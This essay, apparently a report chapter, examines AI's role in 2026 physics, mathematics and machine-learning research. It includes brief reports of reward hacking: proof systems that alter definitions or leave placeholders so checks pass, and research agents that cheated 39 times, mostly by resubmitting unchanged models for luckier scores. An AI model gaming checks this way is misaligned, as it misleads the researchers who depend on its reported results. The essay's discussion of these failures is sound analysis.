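Research on open questions avoids some of these problems because the answers are not in any model's training data, but we still have to ask who framed the question. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a preprint on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Krys, who worked on similar calculations for his doctorate, explains in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that gluons matter because many of the processes at the Large Hadron Collider involve them. The preprint concerns scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probability that particles interact in a particular way. It deals with the case in which one gluon has negative helicity (the direction of its spin relative to its motion) and the rest have positive helicity. Physicists had often presumed that this amplitude was zero in the simplest approximation.

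The question came from Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara, who suspected that the amplitude could exist. Guevara worked out a very complicated expression for it, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reports, but they could not simplify it. When they tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, "It just fumbled," Strominger said. Alex Lupsasca, who works at Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, then joined them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, proposed a simple formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it.

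Anthropic (2026), an OpenAI competitor, argued that the main result was the nonzero amplitude itself, and that the paper would have been interesting even without the simpler formula. That division of credit seems fair. The model's part was to guess a general pattern from worked cases, as BACON did with planetary data, though the model's problem was far harder. A follow-up preprint from OpenAI extends the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

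The researchers also knew that a simple formula was worth looking for. The physics blog 4gravitons, whose author used to work on amplitudes, explains why in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026). In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published a short formula that summarised many separate calculations. Ten years later only a few people were building on it, and the leading figures took about another ten to pay attention. Their successors now routinely look for such simplifications, because these lead to faster methods, and they can give a machine the same goal.

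The same blogger set a harder challenge in August, in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026). He listed unsolved calculations that he thought would need far more computing power or a new technique. Each extra loop, roughly a step in precision, multiplies the work. A month later 4gravitons reported that a team at Anthropic had solved one of them, apparently the nine-loop amplitude for six particles in a simplified theory, for about $1,000. The team's AI followed a difficult procedure that specialists had refined over several papers, rather than a new technique. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less AI help.

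Anthropic paid him to write about the result, though he says he wrote freely, and he did not see the model's logs. He thinks we can learn little from the episode about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do. He writes that AI can probably solve a problem if someone with better programming skills or knowledge of another field could. In the terms used here, the AI supplied Type 1 skill and a good deal of Type 2. Other people had chosen the problem, including Anastasia Volovich, who had proposed the nine-loop calculation as a benchmark at a conference in June.

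Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, has described supervising Claude through one physics paper, which took over 110 drafts and 36 million tokens. He found the model tireless but sloppy, and needed his own expertise to check its work.

An earlier 4gravitons essay, *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t*, lists three obstacles that could stop AI from doing the whole job: its lack of the unwritten know-how that Georgescu and Narayanamurti stress, its lack of the lasting memory that Lee stresses, and the chance that costs stop falling. The blogger rejects the idea that AI must be bad at creativity because it trains on existing work. He also doesn't think its randomness disqualifies it, since human intuition is unreliable too. The first two obstacles are shortages of Type 2 skill. If he is right, general relativity is a poor guide to what AI physicists lack, and better records and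 memory would help them more than simulated sensations.

The nine-loop result does not settle whether he or Zahavy is right, because it needed neither a new concept nor much memory of earlier projects. But it shows that the first obstacle has limits, since several published papers described this recipe well enough for a machine to follow.

### Where physics lacks data and where it lacks ideas

Quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile general relativity with quantum theory, has little data to work with. Physicists expect its effects to become strong at energies about a thousand trillion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider's. They already have several candidate theories and no practical way to choose between them. The 4gravitons blogger says the choice depends on which drawbacks one is willing to accept, and that technical skill won't settle it. More insight might produce a better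 candidate, but physicists couldn't easily tell that it was better.

The dark matter problem is closer to the case of Mercury. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can explain. Most physicists infer unseen matter, as Le Verrier did to explain the orbit of Uranus, while a minority propose changing the law of gravity instead. Physicists have many candidates for the unseen matter, but decades of searches have not found it. They lack observations that would rule out most of the candidates.

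The energy of empty space is the clearest case of missing ideas. Astronomers have measured the effect they attribute to it to within a few per cent, but simple theoretical estimates are too large by a factor of up to 10¹²⁰, and no explanation is generally accepted. A new theory could be checked against the measured value, as general relativity was against Mercury's orbit, and a machine could try many theories quickly. But a single number is a weak test of a million formulas, since many would match it by accident. Einstein's match was much stronger evidence because he had no free constant to adjust when he calculated the drift of Mercury's orbit.

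## Mathematics: open problems solved by AI

Mathematicians need no telescopes, mice or clinical trials, so an attempt at a problem takes little besides thinking. A company can run thousands of attempts at once, and a computer can check many of the results. If scarce insight slows any science by itself, the effect should be clearest in mathematics. The effect of replacing insight with search should be clearest there too. In 2026 AI systems solved open problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

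### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a proof checker and a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and accepts or rejects the whole proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the open problem, and judge whether the answer matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

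It can be hard to decide which precise statement matches an open problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, mentions an AI agent that worked on Paul Erdős's question about the density of sets of whole numbers, roughly the share of all numbers that a set contains. That share can keep fluctuating as one counts higher, so "density" may mean its limit, the highest level it keeps returning to, or the lowest. The agent disproved the claim for the limit and proved it for the highest level. The claim for the lowest level is still open.

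A system that writes its own proofs can also exploit loopholes, such as changing a definition until the statement becomes trivially true or leaving in a placeholder that Lean treats as an assumption. Lean's developers therefore built a stricter tool called Comparator. It compares the statement and every definition behind it with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

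Writing a proof in Lean takes extra work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof took 18 pages but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet include.

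### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Companies' announcements are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers soon withdrew the claim because the model had found solutions already in the literature. The successes of 2026 were real, but the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a lecture that companies announce successes and not failures. They also seldom disclose the cost or the amount of human help.

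Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, built a test to fill these gaps. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human solution to any of them would merit publication in a high-level journal. Bloom acknowledges that the choice reflects his taste. Seven of the 68 concern the same kind of set.

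Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch undercounted its spending, and its failed attempts actually cost about $550 each. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count a third solution that cost $405.

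At one success per 34 attempts, a solution cost about $10,000. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets, and it solved three more problems.

| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
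| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution. On 56 of the other conjectures, Astra failed in all 172 attempts that ran to completion. It solved two conjectures every time, three some of the time, and most never. Because the success rate varied so much between problems, repeating an attempt helped much less than it would have if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every problem.

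Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of conjecture 126 also contain three. A single model can evidently reach the same result in different ways.

The 172 failures are also weak evidence about the problems themselves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, so 12 that Astra had failed to solve were solved within two months. Many of those solutions came from a newer OpenAI model. Anyone who took Astra's failures as evidence for the strong claim would have been wrong about those 12.

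### A tree problem from 1962

Conjecture 548 is a good case for studying what kind of thinking a solution needs, because anyone who knows school algebra can follow the proof. A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph with no loops.

In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every possible tree with *k* points. For example, a graph with 100 points and at least 151 lines should contain every five-point tree. A graph with 150 lines may not, because 25 separate groups of four points, with all six lines drawn inside each group, make 150 lines, and no group has room for a five-point tree.

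Mathematicians already had an easy argument that worked with twice as many lines. If a graph has more than (*k* − 2)*n* lines, one can repeatedly remove any point that has *k* − 2 lines or fewer. Each removal deletes at most *k* − 2 lines, so some lines are left when the process stops, and every remaining point has at least *k* − 1 neighbours. Any tree with *k* points can then be placed in the remaining graph one point at a time, because the point it grows from always has an unused neighbour. Removing the factor of two was the hard part, and mathematicians managed it for many special kinds of tree and graph but not in general.

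Astra's proof uses all *n*! possible orders of the *n* points (*n*! is 1 × 2 × … × *n*). For each order, it counts the lines from the first point to the other points. If the graph has *m* lines, the total over all orders is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each line has two ends and each end comes first in (*n* − 1)! of the orders.

The proof then uses a tree with *k* points, one of which is chosen as its root. A line from the first point to the *j*th point is late if the first *j* points already contain a copy of the tree with its root at the first point, and early otherwise. The proof depends on a lemma that any graph has at most *k* − 2 early lines per order on average. If the graph has no copy of the tree, all the lines are early, so 2*m*(*n* − 1)! is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing by 2(*n* − 1)! shows that *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2, which is the conjecture.

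The lemma is obvious for a star, a tree whose root is joined directly to each of its *k* − 1 other points. In any order, the first *k* − 2 lines are early, and the next one completes the star.

For other trees, Adamczewski and Bloom say only that the proof uses induction, from smaller trees to larger ones. One way is to take a tree for which the lemma holds and attach a new root above the old one. Suppose the line from the first point, A, to the *j*th point, B, is early for the bigger tree. Reversing the first *j* points puts B first and A in place *j*. In this new order, the points before A cannot contain a copy of the old tree with its root at B, because adding A would complete the bigger tree. The line is therefore either early for the old tree or the first late one. Reversing matches these lines one to one, so a new root adds one point to the tree and, on average, at most one early line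 per order. A similar rearrangement deals with two trees joined at a shared root, and these two steps are enough to build every tree.

The proof needs no new concept. Counting over all orders is an old method (David Lubell used it in 1966 for a short proof of a theorem about families of sets), and induction is far older. The clever part is the choice to count the average number of early lines, which is defined for every tree in every graph, so each step of the induction can build on the one before. An induction on the conjecture itself fails because a graph without a large tree may still contain all the smaller ones.

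Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Astra found it in one of three attempts, in 20 hours, 64 years after Erdős and Sós asked the question. It seems to have searched for a long time with familiar tools and hit on the right lemma. Mathematicians don't regard finding a lemma as routine work, however. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them".

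### Tools from elsewhere

Astra used linear algebra to build a counterexample to conjecture 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He considers the proof of conjecture 571 the hardest of the five and expects it to take some time to work out how it relates to earlier work.

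The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May seems to be a clear case of transferring a technique between fields. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Bloom counts it among the few AI results on problems that were famous in their field. Such transfer takes wide knowledge, and a model trained on most of mathematics has more of that than any specialist, which gives it a large advantage in Type 1 skill. It is harder to say whether noticing that a distant technique fits is also a Type 1 skill, since people who do it well get credit for insight.

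### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September OpenAI announced a much bigger result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can do this. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

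The Clay Institute's wording allows an outside force, so this result answers the question as posed, but it does not settle whether a fluid can break down without one. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

People guided much of the work. OpenAI's staff started because of a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they assigned groups of agents to all the open ones. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity and no outside force. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it, gave them the earlier solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents solved it 88 hours after the first agents started. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, people supplied the problem and chose where to direct effort, and the agents did the rest.

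The rumour itself may have helped. The people who found Kepler's law in Qin and Simon's experiment knew there was a law to find, and people who believe a problem has just been solved have a reason to keep working on it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a similar case, involving ten results from Astra that OpenAI had published in August. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that the public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours from a generic prompt and without internet access. Alpöge works for a competitor, and nobody had run a controlled comparison. If he is right, a public model could already have produced those results, but nobody had asked it to.

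Alpöge is also a party to a dispute over Navier–Stokes. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains that he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem, following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI started work on the proof after learning which method the two were using. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. However, it says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models. So the proof may draw on human ideas that readers can't trace.

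### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

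If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but OpenAI has not said whether this is the case. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published only the results it judged significant enough. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

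OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the remaining results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

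The table shows how far people and machines had checked the main results. Press coverage up to late November 2026 reported no journal acceptances for any of them.

| Results | Checked in Lean | Checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August | All ten | No peer review at publication |
| Epoch's five solutions, September | All five | Bloom has written informal accounts |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Yes | Experts trust the Lean check; further scrutiny pending |
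| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | About 42% of main results | Scattered readings; 3 withdrawn, 14 revised in the first days |

Readers disagreed about the quality of the texts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics.

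Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialty, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Seven in 30 may not be low, since a number theorist might find no more of interest in 30 randomly chosen papers by colleagues.

### Posing problems and inventing definitions

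Mathematicians do more than solve stated problems. They also pose new ones, as Erdős did more than a thousand times. They invent definitions, such as that of a group, which captures what all symmetries have in common, and they build theories that connect many results. Litt describes his research as looking for the most basic situation in which mathematicians' understanding fails, and treats problem-solving as secondary.

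Epoch's test leaves all this out. Bloom chose the conjectures, and a computer could recognise a correct answer, so Battleday and Gershman would call these "easy problems", even if they are hard to solve.

OpenAI's October release may contain evidence about whether AI can pose mathematical problems as well as solve them. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model poses problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, researchers could test how well the model poses problems by mixing its questions with those of human specialists and asking experts, who don't know the source, which are worth answering.

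One test proposed in online debates about AI is whether a language model can solve a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people then find compelling and useful. A sceptic replied that a short script could generate new definitions by filling in a formula. Each would define a kind of topological space (a set with a very general notion of nearness) in which every subset with one property also has another. The script would run through every ordered pair from a long list of properties, and the sceptic guessed that some of the results would be new and useful. A list of 200 properties would produce 39,800 definitions.

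The objection is sound. The formula even yields the sequential space, a concept topologists took up in the 1960s, in which every subset that contains the limits of its own sequences is closed. But the script's output did not distinguish this line from thousands of others that didn't matter. The sceptic wanted something stronger, such as a model that was first to find one of the standard notions of curvature, or one that produced concepts about as good as a human scientist's at about the same rate.

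A workable version of the test would limit how many definitions the system may submit. Each definition would have to make a proof possible or much shorter, and mathematicians outside the company would have to use it on other problems. The last condition takes years to check. Physicists needed about two decades to take full notice of the Parke–Taylor formula, and a definition can take even longer. It may also be hard to say who introduced a concept, or when, because concepts tend to emerge gradually. Physicists worked with angular momentum in detail long before anyone had the cross product that textbooks now use to define it.

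Nothing from 2026 clearly passes the test. The count of early lines is new and the proof relies on it, but mathematicians have not yet had time to use it on other problems. For conjecture 1, Bloom supplied the more natural concept after the model had finished, and lattices are an old idea. The techniques behind the unit distance result did spread quickly, but they are not definitions, and the model took them from an existing branch of mathematics.

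### Which claim the results damage

The strong claim is that routine skill and search can never reach some discoveries. Before 2026, the Erdős–Sós conjecture would have been a natural example of a problem that needed insight. Defenders of the claim can now answer that it never did, since the proof is short and its tools are old. But if they reclassify every problem that a machine solves, the claim predicts nothing. They can also answer that Astra has Type 3 skill. In that case the skill exists but isn't especially hard to automate, and its supposed difficulty to automate was the main practical reason to care about it.

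So the strong claim is now doubtful for problems that somebody has already stated. Nobody has yet run the tests that could refute it for posing problems and inventing definitions.

The evidence against the weak claim is less strong. This claim predicts that a system without insight needs many more attempts than the best people. Astra disproved conjecture 74, which Erdős and two colleagues published in 1982, in all six of its attempts, for less than $300 each. This count is not comparable with the number of attempts people made, which appears to be higher, because each of Astra's attempts lasted between 5 and 19 hours and may have included many abandoned ideas. Settling this would require counting the ideas in the transcripts.

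### What sets the pace now

A shortage of taste in choosing among known problems no longer limits mathematics much, because trying them all is cheap. One attempt at each of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August would cost about $196,000 at Epoch's budget per attempt, less than Epoch spent on its experiments with Astra. Taste still matters for posing new problems, since machines can only work through open problems as fast as people or other machines pose ones worth solving.

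Checking is slower, but machines are taking it over too. GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours to write and verify the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes, compared with 88 hours to find the argument. Without a Lean proof, checking depends on referees. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another test in which organisers needed thirty expert referees to grade 39 AI-written proofs. At two referees each, 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 reports.

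Understanding the solutions is the slowest step. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Bloom says the work of understanding the five solutions from Epoch's test has only begun, although Lean guarantees that they are correct. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose that journals and databases record such results as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining them. They compare these results to lithium, which doctors prescribe although nobody fully understands how it works. In their view, an archive of correct proofs nobody can explain does not meet one of the main aims of science.

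For people who want to use AI's results to ask better questions, the limit is the number of mathematicians with time to read them. Someone who only wants to know which statements are true could argue that progress is now limited by computing power and Lean's library. Models may also learn from one another's proofs before people understand them. Many mathematicians already work with AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

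## Machine learning research: whether AI can choose the right experiments

Machine learning researchers, like mathematicians, do nearly all their work on computers. Agents write and debug their code cheaply, and a test on a small model takes minutes. But no program like Lean can check whether an idea will improve a large model. Researchers have to train the large model to find out, which ties up many GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) for days or weeks. They usually have more ideas than they have GPUs to test, so somebody has to choose which ideas to try.

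When people in the field talk about research taste, they mostly mean skill at this choice. It is the everyday form of Type 3 skill, because researchers have no written procedure for deciding which idea deserves the expensive run, or whether a failed test means the idea is wrong or the test was too small. It may also be Type 2 skill that people pick up from hundreds of experiments, as Sourbut argues.

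Suppose a team has ten ideas, one of which works at full scale, and enough GPUs for two full-scale runs. If the team picks two ideas at random, it has a 20% chance of finding the good one. If a colleague picks instead, the chance is 60%. The team would need six runs to match that by picking at random, so in this example the colleague's taste helps as much as tripling the computing power.

### Two research questions without a score

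Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other concerned a model that makes predictions from tables, and how to warn its users when new data no longer resemble the old.

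The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs, the open web and several AI reviewing tools.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. Poor engineering was not the reason, since the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

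Both sets of authors also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents went wrong after their first tests failed. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and took a failure there as proof that the idea was wrong. Because they had started with their most ambitious ideas, they rejected those first. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such warning signal gave an advantage. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

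The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Many of these failures have little to do with insight. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and the agents ignored instructions they had acknowledged, which fits Lee's complaint that agents retain their experience only in notes. Graduate students learn that a failure on a tiny dataset proves little. Kirgis and colleagues call the central failure a lack of creative problem solving, but some of them think the agents reasoned badly or got stuck on an early conclusion.

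Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper, with no option to report that they had got nowhere. Some of the researchers who designed the experiment are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they say this could have influenced the design. The team repeated the question about tables with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. That model found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

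### Seven problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a job with a clear measure of success. They asked agents to train a small model out of each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure.

For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks (standard tests). On each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

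closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 25%, and one that leaves any benchmark at its baseline scores zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

For comparison, Chen and his colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the ten behaviours. The recruits had up to eight hours to develop each idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers).

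The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved every benchmark and preserved the model's general abilities. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost roughly $130 in model use over 6.4 hours, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of GPUs.

Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the people could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. The recruits also may not have been the strongest people in the field. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods per problem, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the best score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The researchers caught 39 cases of cheating among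 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

The experiment compares a person's one careful guess with about 150 attempts by an agent that gets feedback, so it doesn't show which guesses better. Comparing each person's idea with an agent's first idea, or letting people revise theirs for two days, would come closer to showing this.

In a follow-up experiment on taste, Chen's team started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 from whatever the agents chose, and the two groups reached similar scores. In another test, they gave five agents working together five different human ideas. The agents tried a wider range of approaches at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. A good starting point evidently helps little when the next attempt takes half an hour.

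On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method even took the same basic approach, training the model to repeat its own honest answer under pressure. A small model may say that Canberra is the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but say Sydney when someone offers it a tip for that answer. The agent also added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything.

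### Why the same model did so well and so badly

Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results has to come from the tasks and how the researchers set them up.

| | Open research questions | Scored problems |
|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | The question | The behaviour to fix and the benchmarks |
| Feedback to the agent | Written AI reviews | A number after each attempt |
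| Agent's output | One paper per run | About 150 scored methods per problem |
| Standard of comparison | A leading conference | One untested idea at a time |
| Outcome | Both papers rejected | Better than the best human idea on all seven |

The most important difference is probably the numerical score. An agent that receives a low score knows it has failed and can try something else, whereas one that receives a critical review has to work out which objection is fatal. The agents in the first experiment treated fatal and minor objections much alike. Simon's reply to Polanyi assumed that somebody had supplied a test for a good answer, and agents in these experiments did well only when they were given one.

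People had used their taste to choose the benchmarks for the scored problems. Chen's team once let agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse. Battleday and Gershman would say that the people who chose the benchmarks had already done the hard part.

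Even a good set of benchmarks stops being informative after a while. The team ran separate audits on methods from different places in the rankings, with one AI system playing a difficult user and another grading the replies. On deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. Most of the later attempts therefore seem to have produced little real improvement, although the team tested too few methods to be sure.

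Other alignment problems have no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. By contrast, the papers that Nguyen and his co-author rejected were easy to recognise as bad.

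### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured in their own laboratories

AI companies have much more data than outside researchers on whether AI can choose the right experiments, but they also have an interest in the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that, by the company's own definition and measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

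By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. That seems right, since an agent can spend eight hours on a job that a person would do in one hour or would never bother to do.

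An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked on tasks with checkable outcomes. Their success rate generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning is a very small fraction of the text its agents write. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, though, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence even if the project's code runs to thousands of lines.

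OpenAI classified its agents' work using a list of more than sixty tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). *Toward an O\*NET* also rates how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch acknowledges that its own ratings are subjective.

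Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the research. The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real. But the percentage depends heavily on how one counts the work, since it is hard to compare a hundred routine evaluations with one decision about the next model's design.

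People have become a constraint on the work at Anthropic, where they now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In one future Anthropic describes, according to The Decoder, AI makes companies of 100 people as productive as companies of 10,000 or more while people keep control of the direction. Anthropic sees itself on this path. If it is right, taste is one of the main things it will still need people for.

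### Ways to test taste directly

To test directly whether a model can choose experiments, and not just carry them out, researchers can stop a research session partway and ask the model what to do next. In one such comparison, from an Anthropic report summarised by gentic.news, Anthropic's best model in November 2025 picked a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time.

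That is the most direct evidence so far that AI is catching up with people in taste. But it covers one step at a time, and the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and his colleagues were quite good at single steps. They reran tests and added checks when reviewers objected. They never abandoned the project's whole approach, though, and someone comparing single steps might not notice that.

Another way is to ask for forecasts. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions. They tested six models on advances that came after each model's knowledge cutoff. Depending on the question, a model had to say whether an advance would happen by a certain date, choose which of four approaches would achieve it, give a date, or write a full proposal.

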